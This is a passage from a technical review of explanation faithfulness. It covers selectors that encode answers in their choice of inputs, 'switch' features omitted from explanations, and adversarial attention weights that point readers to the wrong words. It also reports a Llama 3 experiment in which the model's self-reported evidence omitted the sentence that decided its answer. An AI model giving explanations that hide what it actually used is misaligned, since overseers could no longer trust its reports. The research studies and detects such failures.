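Unlike attention, a hard selector removes hours before the predictor runs, so they cannot act through their neighbours' hidden states. Write $m(x)$ for the mask that the selector computes from the full record $x$, and $f$ for the predictor. The prediction is

$$\hat y = f\big(m(x) \odot x\big)$$

The predictor receives only the readings from the hours the selector keeps. If the selector keeps the same hours for two patients and their readings in those hours match, both patients get the same prediction, whatever their readings in the other hours. The design guarantees this, so a removal test is unnecessary.

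But $x$ appears twice in the formula. The predictor receives only the kept hours, but the selector's choice of which hours to keep can depend on any of the 24. If a reading at hour 9 makes the selector keep hour 17 instead of hour 18, the prediction depends on hour 9, which is blank on the map.

### A limit on the amount of information

A noisy bottleneck comes with a different guarantee. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Only from Selected Evidence*, prove it for a model that diagnoses patients from EEG recordings of brain activity. Their model turns the selected evidence $E$ into a distribution $q(z \mid E)$, draws a vector $Z$ from it, and predicts from $Z$ alone. Information therefore passes along a chain from the record $X$ to $E$, then to $Z$, then to the prediction $\hat Y$. By the data-processing inequality, no step in such a chain can hold more information about the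 record than the step before it, so

$$I(\hat Y; X) \le I(Z; X) \le I(Z; E)$$

The Kullback–Leibler penalty used in training is never smaller than the last of these. If $\bar q(z)$ is the average of $q(z \mid E)$ over all patients and $p(z)$ is the fixed reference distribution, then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid E)\,\|\,p(z)\big) = I(Z; E) + \mathrm{KL}\big(\bar q(z)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

and the final term cannot be negative. Putting the two together gives

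$$I(\hat Y; X) \le \mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid E)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

In practice the bound can be too loose to matter. At the end of training, the penalty was 43.9 nats for telling normal from abnormal recordings and 39.2 for detecting seizures. A yes-or-no prediction can carry at most 0.69 nats, so these bounds don't limit how much the bottleneck can reveal about the predicted class.

The bound also depends on the noise, which Wang and colleagues remove after training by predicting from the mean of the distribution. Suppose $Z$ is a single number with a standard deviation of 1, and the encoder sets its mean to 0.1 for patients who will die and −0.1 for those who will survive. The penalty is $0.1^2/2 = 0.005$ nats, and a predictor that uses the sign of the noisy draw is right about 54% of the time. Without the noise, the sign is always right, and if half the patients die, the prediction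 carries 0.69 nats of information about the outcome, more than a hundred times the bound. Wang and colleagues therefore claim the bound only for the noisy path used in training.

A tighter limit would not stop a selector from encoding the answer in its choice of hours. A yes-or-no answer needs only 0.69 nats, so any limit loose enough to allow an accurate prediction also lets the selector encode the answer.

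### Passing the answer through the mask

The selector could use all 24 hours to predict whether the patient will die, then keep hour 1 if the answer is yes and hour 2 if it is no. The predictor only has to learn that seeing hour 1 means death. It can be perfectly accurate while ignoring every reading, and the map for a dying patient shows a dark cell at hour 1 even though nothing happened then.

*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) calls this "encoding" and proves that training can favour it. The result covers selectors and predictors trained together with a penalty that grows with the number of kept inputs. If the inputs fully determine the class, and there are at least as many inputs as classes, the best solution keeps at most one input per case. The penalty does not count the information in the pattern of kept inputs, so a code incurs a smaller penalty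 than real evidence.

The choice of mask can encode more than a class label. A selector that keeps two of 24 hours of data has 276 possible masks, enough to encode a risk of death to within about 0.2 percentage points.

Jethani and colleagues trained L2X's selector and predictor on images of handwritten digits, letting the selector pass only one pixel per image to the predictor. The predictor identified 96.0% of the digits from that pixel, compared with 97.8% for a model that received all 784 pixels. One pixel's brightness cannot distinguish ten digits, so the information must have come from the pixel's position.

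The usual scores do not catch this. The predictor gives the right answer from the kept pixel, so sufficiency looks excellent. Training a new model on the same masked images doesn't catch it either, as Jethani and colleagues point out, because the new model can learn the same code.

A selector can also encode its answer in the values it shows. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, give the example of a film review that mentions a terrible day and a film that was "not great". The selector uses "not great" to decide that the review is negative, then keeps "terrible" because that word more often goes with negative reviews. The explanation looks sensible even though "terrible" describes the reviewer's day. A clinical selector could likewise base its answer on data from hour 9 and show an alarming but irrelevant reading from hour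 17.

### Inputs that decide which other inputs matter

A selector can omit a feature $x_1$ that determines whether $x_2$ or $x_3$ matters. In Jethani and colleagues' example, a patient has chest pain and $x_1$ is troponin, a blood marker of heart damage. If troponin is abnormal, a heart scan may be the best guide to the risk of death. If it is normal, the pain may have nothing to do with the heart, and a chest X-ray may be more informative. The selector can check troponin and pass only the appropriate image to the predictor, which can tell from the type of image which rule to apply. Troponin then affects every prediction but appears in none of the explanations, and a doctor would probably find nothing wrong with them.

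Jethani and colleagues prove that when each branch uses a different set of inputs, the solution with the lowest training loss always omits the input that chooses between them. Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026), in *Hide&Seek*, extend the result to any input that matters only through the range it falls in, which they call a switch feature, even if the two branches use the same inputs. Their proof takes a correct selector and changes it to omit the switch feature whenever its value falls in one chosen range. The predictor learns that a blank means "in that range", so its predictions stay the same while the explanation gets shorter. The best range to omit is the most common one. If troponin is the switch feature and is normal in 70% of patients, there is a solution that omits it for at least 70% of them and has a lower training loss than the correct one, although training may not find that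 solution.

Both teams tested this on artificial data in which the sign of an eleventh variable, the switch, decides which of the other ten determine the outcome. Positive and negative signs are equally common, so by the theorem a selector can omit the switch at least half the time. Ellinson and colleagues found that L2X identified the switch in about 58% of cases. INVASE, a similar method that can keep a different number of inputs for each case, identified it in about 51%. Jethani and colleagues had earlier found rates of 38 to 47% for INVASE and 24 to 62% for L2X, depending on the dataset. INVASE found 83 to 90% of the relevant inputs, and would have found at least 99.8% if it had always included the switch.

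Puli and colleagues give a definition that covers all these cases. Let $S$ be the set of kept inputs and $a$ their values. An explanation encodes if, for selections that occur with positive probability,

$$p\big(y \mid x_S = a,\ m(x) = S\big) \ne p\big(y \mid x_S = a\big)$$

The right-hand side is the probability of the outcome given the kept values. The left-hand side also conditions on the selector having chosen those inputs. If the two probabilities differ, the choice itself carries further information about the outcome. This can happen only if the kept values leave some doubt about whether the selector would have chosen those inputs, and resolving that doubt would help predict the outcome.

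Puli and colleagues illustrate the definition with three fair coins, which can be recast as the three tests in the chest-pain example. Suppose troponin, the heart scan and the chest X-ray are each abnormal in half of patients, independently. When troponin is abnormal, the probability of death is 0.9 if the scan is abnormal and 0.1 if it is normal. When troponin is normal, the probability depends on the X-ray in the same way. If we know only that the scan is abnormal, the probability of death is $0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.7$. But the selector shows the scan only when troponin is abnormal, so if we also know that it selected the scan, the probability is 0.9. The explanation encodes because these two probabilities differ. If it also showed troponin, both would be 0.9 and it would not encode.

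### Gates that select nothing in particular

Some designs replace the hard mask with a gate, a number between 0 and 1 for each position that scales what passes through. Wang and colleagues penalise the average size of the gates, to keep the selection small, and any change in them when the recording is slightly altered, to keep it stable. They also prove that these penalties do not ensure that the selection is specific to the patient. If every patient gets the same gates, the stability penalty is zero, and the size penalty depends only on how small the gates are.

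For example, a gate of 0.1 at every hour for every patient gives a size penalty of 0.1 and perfect stability. The map is uniformly pale, but the predictor can scale the whole record back up. A hard gate that keeps only hour 24 for every patient gives a more accurate map, since the predictor does use only that hour. It also does not encode by Puli and colleagues' definition, because a choice that never varies carries no information. But the map cannot show what was different about a particular patient. Comparing several patients' maps reveals this problem, though a test for encoding does not.

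The position of the gate in the network matters too. Wang and colleagues apply theirs to the hidden states of a large pretrained encoder. They correctly state that any feature that affects the prediction must pass through the gates, but it may pass through the gate for a different position. If the encoder has already mixed the hours, closing the gate at hour 9 leaves that hour's contribution to the vector at hour 17. A reader of the map will take the guarantee to apply to readings, when it applies only to hidden states.

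Wang and colleagues freeze their encoder, so it cannot adapt to the gates, although it may have learned to mix positions during pretraining. An encoder trained together with the gates could mix them more, because gathering the whole record into one position lets the gate keep only that position and so reduces the size penalty. Masking the raw readings instead, as Lei and colleagues did with words, prevents this.

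### Random masks for testing and training

Jethani and colleagues' test for encoding, EVAL-X, trains a separate network to predict the outcome from randomly masked records. For each training example, it keeps every input with probability 0.5, regardless of the input's value:

$$\max_\eta\ \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\,\mathbb{E}_{r \sim \mathrm{Bernoulli}(0.5)}\big[\log q_\eta(y \mid r \odot x)\big]$$

Because the masks are chosen at random, their pattern carries no information about the outcome, and the network has to learn from the values. With enough data and capacity, it learns $p(y \mid x_S)$ for every set $S$, which is the right-hand side of Puli and colleagues' inequality. To test a selector, one gives its selections to this network. If accuracy collapses, the original predictor was relying on a code.

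REAL-X builds the same idea into the explainer. Its predictor trains only on random masks, and its selector learns to choose the few inputs that let the predictor perform best. Because the predictor never adapts to the selector's choices, the two cannot develop a code in which the choice of inputs conveys the answer. For comparison, Jethani and colleagues trained BASE-X, which uses the same optimisation method but trains the selector and predictor together. The table shows accuracy on the handwritten digits.

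| Method | With its own predictor | With EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X (one pixel) | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

L2X falls almost to chance. Comparing REAL-X with BASE-X is the most informative, because it isolates the effect of training the predictor separately. REAL-X still loses seven points, even though its predictor and EVAL-X have the same training objective. Presumably its selector learned to choose masks that suited the errors of one particular network.

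On the artificial data, REAL-X selected the switch every time, but 3% to 11% of the inputs it selected were irrelevant, compared with 1% to 3% for INVASE.

Jethani and colleagues also trained the methods to detect an enlarged heart in chest X-rays, about half of which showed the condition. L2X reached 75.0% with its own predictor but 54.0% with EVAL-X, and BASE-X fell from 74.3% to 51.7%, so without the encoded answer, their selected regions supported predictions little better than chance. Two radiologists then ranked the four methods' selections on 50 X-rays by whether they contained enough information for a diagnosis. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, ahead of BASE-X at 2.29, INVASE at 2.85 and L2X at 3.57. This is strong evidence that REAL-X's selections are plausible, but not that they are faithful. The radiologists might have ranked a method just as highly if it encoded the answer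 in which part of the heart's outline it selected.

EVAL-X also has a weakness with sparse explanations. When each of 24 hours has an even chance of being kept, only about one mask in 56,000 keeps two hours or fewer, so the network is trained on almost no records as sparse as the ones it has to evaluate. Ellinson and colleagues suggest that this is why REAL-X predicts less well when its selections are very small. Drawing the number of kept hours at random first, then choosing which hours to keep, would include more sparse masks in training.

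EVAL-X can also miss encoding that uses values instead of positions. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) tests two encoding methods for text, one of which chooses words by how strongly they are associated with a particular label. Neither method's accuracy dropped by more than 10% under EVAL-X, the paper's threshold for detection, at any explanation length from 10 to 100 tokens. The chosen words do predict the label, so a network that learned from values predicts that label from them.

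Puli and colleagues explain why this is possible. They prove that the highest EVAL-X score always belongs to an explanation that doesn't encode, but reaching that score may take more inputs than the budget allows. Below the maximum, encoding explanations can outscore honest ones. Their remedy, STRIPE-X, subtracts a penalty for the information in the choice of inputs:

$$\text{STRIPE-X} = \text{EVAL-X} - \alpha\, \mathbb{E}\big[ I\big(y;\ \mathbf{1}[m(x) = S] \mid x_S = a\big) \big]$$

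The indicator $\mathbf{1}[m(x)=S]$ is 1 when the selector chooses $S$ and 0 otherwise. The penalty is zero for an explanation that doesn't encode. The scores below are for the chest-pain example. They use the average log-probability of the true outcome as EVAL-X and set $\alpha = 20$, the value Puli and colleagues used.

| Explanation shows | Encodes | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troponin and the image that matters | No | −0.33 | −0.33 |
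| Only the image that matters | Yes | −0.44 | −2.48 |
| The heart scan for every patient | No | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| Troponin for every patient | No | −0.69 | −0.69 |

When only one input can be kept, EVAL-X gives the image that matters the highest score, and REAL-X selects it. Puli and colleagues found that REAL-X, limited to one input, left out the switch in at least 80% of simulated cases and in every case of an image task where a coloured patch determined which of two animal pictures set the label. Jethani and colleagues' REAL-X could keep as many inputs as it needed, so their perfect result is consistent with this finding. A tight limit on length can force an explanation to encode even when the training procedure is sound.

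STRIPE-X reverses the preference, but its ranking is debatable. Troponin alone carries no information about the outcome here, yet an explanation that always shows it scores far above one that shows the right image. That ranking makes sense for someone checking explanations for hidden information, but a doctor who could see only one item would rather have the image. STRIPE-X also relies on trained networks to estimate both of its terms, and their errors can produce false alarms.

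Encoding can also occur without joint training. Puli and colleagues wrote film reviews whose last sentence either confirmed the adjectives or told the reader to swap them. They asked the language model Llama 3 to give each review's sentiment and list every word it had relied on. On more than 70% of the reviews, it listed the adjective that described the film but omitted the last sentence, which determined which adjective applied.

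All these tests check whether the selected values predict the outcome, so their results describe the data rather than the model unless the labels come from the model. Puli and colleagues make this distinction and explain a model by replacing the recorded outcomes with draws from its predictions. Even then, EVAL-X can show that the displayed hours contain enough information for the prediction, but not that the original predictor used it.

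### Selecting without sight of the full record

The leaks all start with a selector that receives everything. Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, work out exactly what a selector has to avoid. They call it label leakage when the choice of inputs reveals something about the outcome beyond the kept values, which matches Puli and colleagues' encoding. Feature leakage is when the choice reveals something about the values left out. A selector is free of both if and only if the probability of each selection depends solely on the values in that selection:

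$$p\big(m(x) = S \mid x, y\big) = p\big(m(x) = S \mid x_S\big)$$

Their example has two independent features, each 0 or 1, and an outcome equal to their sum. For (1, 1) the selector keeps the first feature, for (0, 1) and (1, 0) it keeps the second, and for (0, 0) it keeps neither. The four masked records are all different, so the predictor can recover both features and the sum exactly, even though the selector removes 62.5% of the values.

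The condition is so strict that ordinary selectors cannot meet it. For example, if a selector that keeps the hour with the highest lactate shows hour 17 with a lactate of 4, the reader learns that lactate was no higher in any of the 23 blank hours. Any selector that scores every hour and keeps the top few leaks in this way. The leak may be harmless, and the practical question is how much these selectors leak.

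SUWR (sequential unmasking without reversion), a method from Oosterhuis and colleagues, meets this requirement by revealing inputs gradually. The selector starts with every input hidden. At each step it uses only the values it has already uncovered to decide whether to stop or which inputs to uncover next. It can never cover an input up again, and when it stops, the predictor receives everything it has uncovered. A value that stays hidden therefore cannot have influenced the selection. In the chest-pain case, SUWR would have to uncover troponin before it could choose the right image, so troponin would appear in the explanation. The order of the steps also shows how the prediction developed.

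This works well when a few inputs indicate where to look next, but less well when the selector must find a brief crisis. The first choice cannot depend on the patient, so the selector may have to uncover many uneventful hours before it reaches hour 17, and all of them stay in the explanation. Oosterhuis and colleagues report high accuracy with few selected features, and conjecture that when every combination of feature values is possible, SUWR covers every leak-free way of selecting. If they are right, leak-free selection cannot avoid these long explanations.

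### Replacing blanks with random values

Ellinson and colleagues still let the selector see the full record but try to hide its choices from the predictor. Their model, Hide&Seek, blends each input with a substitute, as Dynamask does, but draws the substitute at random from the same feature in other records. The mask values lie between 0 and 1, so the whole model is differentiable and the selector and predictor can be trained together. A conventional mask replaces hidden values with zeros, and the predictor can learn what the zeros mean. An ordinary troponin value drawn at random gives it no such signal. On the artificial data, Hide&Seek and REAL-X both identified the switch in a median of 100% of cases. Hide&Seek ran in 5 seconds, REAL-X in 76 seconds and INVASE in well over an hour.

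Ellinson and colleagues argue that leakage is impossible if the mask is strictly zero or one and each replacement comes from the distribution of the missing values given the kept ones. They treat the selection as fixed in advance, but a selector's choice depends on the values. Suppose $x_3$ is the answer, and $x_1$ and $x_2$ are unrelated coin flips. The selector always keeps one coin, if possible one that shows 1 when the answer is yes and one that shows 0 when it is no. Everything else gets a fresh random value. The predictor then receives 1 for both coins with probability 0.375 when the answer is yes and 0.125 when it is no, so the choice of coin leaks information about the answer. In this example training would not favour the leak, because keeping $x_3$ instead also uses only one input and gives a perfect prediction. Still, random replacement only makes leaks harder to exploit and does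 not rule them out.

Hide&Seek also uses simpler replacements than those assumed in the argument, because it draws each feature independently of the others. When features are correlated, a replacement may not fit with the values around it, and the predictor could learn to detect it. Ellinson and colleagues tested this by raising the correlation between every pair of features as high as 0.9, and Hide&Seek still found the switch in at least 99.4% of cases. Vital signs are a harder test, because a heart rate taken from another patient may stand out between readings from an hour before and an hour after.

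Real features caused a different problem. On records of credit-card customers with artificial outcomes that depended on a switch, Hide&Seek found 87 to 96% of the relevant features, more than INVASE or REAL-X, but 28 to 39% of the features it selected were irrelevant to the outcome.

### Explanations computed for one class

Explanations with no trained selector can also leak information about the answer. SHAP, LIME, Integrated Gradients and gradient-weighted attention all compute their scores for a chosen class. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023) show in *Don't be fooled* that highlighting the top-scoring inputs can then make that class look more likely than the full set of inputs does.

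Suppose a model predicts death by adding four pieces of evidence, worth 1.5, 1.0, −1.2 and −1.0 on the logit scale. The total is 0.3, a probability of 57%. An explanation for "death" ranks the first two highest because they support that class, and a reader who sees only those two gets a total of 2.5, or 92%. The model did use both pieces, but the explanation omits the negative evidence that kept the probability close to 50%.

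Leakage is worst when the explanation method uses the true outcome to choose which inputs to keep. Jethani and colleagues prove that the selected inputs can then predict outcomes better, on average, than the complete record, which is possible only because the choice of inputs reveals the outcome. They describe a patient whose chance of readmission is 55% given the full discharge notes. If the explanation drops "denies" from "pt denies chest pain", the chance may appear to be 80%.

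Using the predicted class avoids that average gain, since the prediction adds no information to the record, but it can still produce overconfidence for individual patients. Jethani and colleagues imagine a clinician at the start of a shift who reads only the highlighted parts of the notes for a patient with a 52% predicted risk of death. The clinician would miss the reassuring passages, and this could also affect the patient's care.

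Sufficiency rewards this kind of overshooting, but fidelity error does not. Nnamdi and colleagues' search objective also rewards it whenever the weight $\lambda$ on matching the original probability is below 1.

Jethani and colleagues recommend what they call distribution-aware methods, which look for a selection $S$ that preserves the probabilities of all the classes:

$$\min_S\ \mathrm{KL}\big(p(y \mid x)\,\|\,p(y \mid x_S)\big)$$

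For the patient above, the best pair is 1.5 and −1.2. They add up to the original total of 0.3, and the doctor sees one strong reason for concern and one strong reason for doubt. REAL-X already works this way, and Jethani and colleagues introduce versions of SHAP that do the same. The drawback is that a single colour on the map no longer means "this raised the risk", so the display has to mark the direction of each piece of evidence separately.

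## Experiments that change the attention weights of trained models

In 2019 several teams replaced the attention weights in trained text classifiers and left the rest of the network unchanged. They reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, very different weights should lead to a different prediction. Jain and Wallace ran the best-known of these experiments.

Jain and Wallace's tasks included sorting film reviews and news articles, answering questions about a passage, and judging whether one sentence follows from another. Two tasks used MIMIC-III discharge summaries, which averaged about 2,000 tokens. In one, the model had to predict whether the hospital had coded the patient as diabetic. The training set for this task had 7,734 summaries, 1,353 of them positive. In the other, the model had to distinguish chronic from acute anemia. The main models were bidirectional LSTMs, a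 kind of recurrent network. For comparison, they also trained an averaging model, which passes each word's vector separately through one small layer, so each hidden state depends on only one word.

### Agreement with gradients and deletion

Before changing any attention weights, Jain and Wallace compared them with two other measures of each word's importance. The first was the gradient of the prediction with respect to the word, with the attention weights held fixed. The second was leave-one-out, the change in the prediction when the word is removed. They measured agreement using Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A τ of 0.47 means that the rankings agree on about 74% of pairs, and a τ of 0.08 means that they agree on 54%, barely better than chance.

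| Task and class | LSTM, gradient | LSTM, leave-one-out | Averaging model, gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes, positive | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.68 |
| Diabetes, negative | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| Anemia, chronic | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.81 |
| Anemia, acute | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.81 |
| Film reviews (IMDB), positive | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.66 |
| Baseball or hockey posts, baseball | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

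Across all tasks, the average correlation with gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 for the LSTMs and from 0.48 to 0.84 for the averaging models.

The gap between the two kinds of model comes largely from mixing. With the weights fixed, the gradient of the score with respect to word $t$ is

$$\nabla_{x_t} s = \sum_k \alpha_k \nabla_{x_t} v_k$$

In the averaging model, word $t$ affects only its own hidden state, so the sum reduces to $\alpha_t \nabla_{x_t} v_t$. The attention weight is then a factor in the score that Jain and Wallace compared it with, so a high correlation is unsurprising. In an LSTM, word $t$ also affects the hidden states of other words, so the sum includes their attention weights too.

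Low values of τ might also reflect noise. A summary of 1,858 tokens has about 1.7 million pairs, and most compare two words that hardly matter. Jain and Wallace accept that this could lower τ, but note that gradients and leave-one-out scores cover the same irrelevant words, and the average τ between those two was still more than 0.2 higher than between attention and either one. They can't rule out that attention ranks the top few words correctly and the rest incorrectly. Attention maps would then be more useful than these figures suggest, since people mostly look at the darkest words.

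### Shuffled weights and adversarial weights

Jain and Wallace kept each text's hidden states fixed, shuffled its attention weights 100 times and recorded the median change in the prediction. In one example, a negative film review, the word "waste" had a high attention weight and the model gave a 0.01 probability that the review was positive. Shuffling the weights changed this probability by a median of 0.006. Across whole datasets, they found many texts where shuffling made little difference even though one word had a large weight.

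These changes are small partly because they are measured in probabilities. The curve that turns scores into probabilities is nearly flat around 0.01, so moving a prediction from 0.01 to 0.016 takes the same change in the underlying score as moving one from 0.50 to 0.62. The shuffling test therefore understates how much the weights affect the score when predictions are confident.

The second experiment was a deliberate search for the most different weights that would leave the prediction alone:

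$$\max_{\tilde\alpha}\ \mathrm{JSD}(\tilde\alpha, \alpha) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |\hat y(\tilde\alpha) - \hat y(\alpha)| \le \epsilon$$

The tolerance $\epsilon$ was 0.01 for classification and 0.05 for question answering. The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures the distance between two sets of weights. It is 0 when the sets are identical and $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ when no word has weight in both. If some share of the weight moves to words that had none and the rest is unchanged, the JSD is that share times 0.69.

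For many texts, the search found attention weights whose difference from the original weights was close to the maximum of 0.69. In the review above, it found weights that highlight "was" instead of "waste" and give almost the same prediction. Jain and Wallace argue that the two words cannot both be responsible for the output, so a map that highlights either one is misleading. Finding such alternative weights was only slightly harder for texts with one very large weight.

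The positive diabetes cases were an exception. When the model predicted diabetes, shuffling the weights changed the prediction a lot, and the search could find only weights similar to the original ones. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words in the summary almost guarantee the diagnosis, and the model has to attend to them. Summaries for patients without diabetes have no such words, so the weights could vary widely without much effect on the prediction. The attention weights can therefore matter much more for a model's positive predictions than for its negative ones.

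### Could a real model produce these maps?

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, raised two objections. The first is that attention weights depend on the rest of the network, because the parameters that compute them are learned together with all the others. Jain and Wallace's search instead chose weights separately for each text, and no trained model had produced them. The second is that an explanation need not be the only one. An average film review in this dataset has 179 words, so many different sets of weights can match a single output number, as the equations for the weighted average imply.

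The first objection is a good reason not to treat the adversarial weights as a rival explanation. It is weaker against the claim that the output didn't depend much on the attention weights, as is Bhardwaj and colleagues' point about which weights a head can produce. Jain and Wallace concede that the attention module might be unlikely to produce the adversarial weights, and that several explanations may be plausible at once.

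Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests and ran them on LSTMs for the two-class tasks. In the simplest test, they trained a model with its attention weights fixed to be uniform. F1 fell from 0.775 with learned weights to 0.706 with uniform ones on the diabetes task, but only from 0.964 to 0.960 on AG News, where the model sorts articles into business and world news. They concluded that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it" and dropped both news tasks from the remaining tests.

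That conclusion needs some care, because a trained model can rely on attention even when another model could work without it. Tutek and Šnajder trained LSTMs with learned attention on the same datasets and replaced the attention weights only after training. The table compares their results with Wiegreffe and Pinter's, as losses in F1 points out of 100.

| Task | Uniform from the start (Wiegreffe and Pinter) | Uniform after training (Tutek and Šnajder) | Shuffled after training (Tutek and Šnajder) |
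|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 6.9 | All (F1 of 0) | All (F1 of 0) |
| Anemia | 3.9 | 21.6 | 22.4 |
| IMDB | 2.3 | 10.0 | 13.4 |
| SST | 0.9 | 2.8 | 5.0 |
| AG News | 0.4 | 2.3 | 3.9 |
| Baseball or hockey | 0.8 | 9.8 | 14.1 |

On every task, replacing the weights after training hurt performance more than training with uniform weights did. The diabetes model no longer identified any diabetic patients, although a model trained with uniform weights did fairly well. A model trained with uniform weights can adapt to them, so its performance is evidence of what the task requires, not of what the original model used. The same is true of models retrained after features are removed.

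Tutek and Šnajder also offer a reason why changing the attention weights barely affects some models. They passed each hidden state through the output layer on its own, as if it had all the attention. On AG News the resulting probabilities averaged 0.887, so nearly any hidden state would have given a confident answer by itself, and how the network averages them makes little difference. On the anemia dataset, where changing the weights did far more harm, the average was 0.568.

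Tutek and Šnajder also penalised the distance between each hidden state and the vector of its own word. On AG News, the average probability fell to 0.615, and shuffling the attention weights lowered F1 by 14.6 points instead of 3.9. Before shuffling, F1 was 95.0, compared with 95.9 for the ordinary model. They consider the greater fragility under shuffling good for interpretability, since fewer alternative attention maps now give the same answer. In a preliminary experiment, adding recurrent layers to the ordinary models had the opposite effect. On IMDB, the drop in F1 from shuffling shrank from 13.4 points with one layer to 3.8 with two and 1.4 with three.

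### Eight seeds and a trained adversary

Attention maps can also differ because training is random. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight models that differed only in their random seeds and compared their attention maps. On SST, a set of short film reviews, the maps stayed much the same. On negative diabetes cases, they varied widely even without an adversary, so it is less significant that Jain and Wallace's search found very different weights for those cases.

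An attention map that changes with the random seed can't be presented as a finding about the patient, so this gives only limited support to the defence of attention.

To answer their own first objection, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a complete adversarial model $a$ to copy the predictions of a base model $b$ while moving its attention as far away as possible:

$$\mathcal{L} = |\hat y_a - \hat y_b| - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

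Here $\lambda$ sets how strongly training rewards different attention weights. One set of parameters has to work for every text, so the adversary is much more constrained than a search run separately for each text.

On diabetes, one adversary matched the base model's F1 of 0.775 while its attention weights differed from the base model's by an average JSD of 0.409. On IMDB, another reached an F1 of 0.906 with a JSD of 0.405. Moving nearly 60% of the attention weight onto words that had none would produce a JSD of about this size. Raising the JSD to 0.646 on diabetes lowered F1 to 0.690, but on IMDB F1 was still 0.888 at a JSD of 0.691, where the two sets of weights are almost completely different.

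Jain and Wallace's finding therefore holds in a weaker form. Accurate models with very different attention exist, but they are harder to obtain than the text-by-text search suggested, especially for diabetes. Tutek and Šnajder doubt that the test is very informative. An adversary trained to match the base model's predictions must also match its mistakes, which may push it towards the same patterns in the data and so towards similar attention. And without knowing which words are reasonable evidence, we can't tell whether a high JSD reflects a misleading attention map or just another sensible one.

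### Borrowed weights in a simpler model

The fourth test measures whether the weights are useful outside the network that produced them. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a simple model that processes each word separately and made it average the words using weights taken from elsewhere. The table gives its F1.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
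| Learned by the simple model itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Ordinary LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Trained adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The LSTM's weights were better than those the simple model learned itself, and on three of the four tasks they were far better than the adversary's. Wiegreffe and Pinter take this as evidence that ordinary attention learns something about which words matter.

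The diabetes comparison, 0.753 against 0.503, slightly overstates the advantage of ordinary attention, because Wiegreffe and Pinter used adversaries trained with $\lambda = 0.001$ for this test, and at that setting the diabetes adversary's own F1 had already fallen to 0.690. The IMDB comparison is fairer. The IMDB adversary itself scored 0.905, as good as the base model, but the simple model scored only 0.700 with the adversary's weights.

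This is probably because the adversary attends to hidden states that contain information from other words, and the simple model has no such hidden states. If so, the adversary is an accurate network whose attention map points readers to the wrong words. Ordinary training did not produce such a network on this task, but nothing in the architecture prevents it.

Both sets of weights worked equally well on the anemia dataset. Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute this to the data, in which positive cases are common and tend to contain a few indicative words. The adversary was also closer to the base model on this dataset, with a JSD of about 0.58.

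A good score with borrowed weights shows that the highlighted words, weighted this way, help predict the label. That is mainly a fact about the data, and it doesn't prove that the LSTM relied on those words. The weights also come from a network that has processed the whole text, so they can pass some of the information it extracted to the simple model, much as a selector can encode the answer in its choice of inputs.

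### Where the two papers agree

Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted much of the first paper, although the titles suggest a flat contradiction. They found its correlation experiments convincing. They also confirmed, this time with trained models, that very different attention weights can accompany the same predictions in some tasks, and wrote that this should give pause to anyone looking for "one true, faithful interpretation" of a model. They saw value in the idea of testing alternative weights, too.

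They did not accept that this shows attention is not explanation. Part of the disagreement is over what "explanation" means. If an explanation only has to be a plausible account of a decision, finding another account doesn't refute it. The two papers are fairly close on how to find out what the model used, and in both, anyone who presents an attention map as an explanation has to show that it reflects what the model used.

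### Zeroing the highest weights

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested a weaker claim: that attention weights correctly rank the hidden states, rather than the original words, by importance. Their models classified questions by topic and reviews by star rating, with five or ten possible classes. Many of the models used attention twice, first over the words in each sentence and then over the sentences. Serrano and Smith set chosen weights in the last attention layer to zero, rescaled the others to sum to one, and checked how the output changed.

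The results for single weights were mildly encouraging. Removing the item with the highest weight nearly always changed the output more than removing a random item, and in the exceptions the two weights were usually close. But even when the highest weight exceeded the random item's by 0.4, the difference in effect was often close to zero, and in the great majority of texts removing the top item didn't change the model's decision. Serrano and Smith suspect that the evidence was often spread over the text. For example, a question about sport may mention sport in several sentences, any one of which is enough to classify the question.

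They then removed items in ranked order until the decision changed, which should take few removals if the ranking is good. Ranking by attention usually beat a random order, but ranking by the gradient of the output with respect to each weight, ignoring the weight's size, often did much better. In every model with an encoder, the gradient ranking changed the decision first in at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention ranking did. Multiplying the gradient by the weight, the basic step in gradient-weighted attention, often helped a little more.

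The number of items that had to be removed to change a decision depended heavily on the encoder. With recurrent encoders, it was often a very large share of the items, even in models that attended to hundreds of separate words. It was far smaller with convolutional encoders, which combined each word with only its two nearest neighbours on either side. It was smaller still with no encoder, and attention then ranked the items about as well as gradients did, or better. This matches the results from Jain and Wallace's averaging models and suggests that much of the trouble with attention maps begins in the layers below the attention.

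### Models trained to hide what they use

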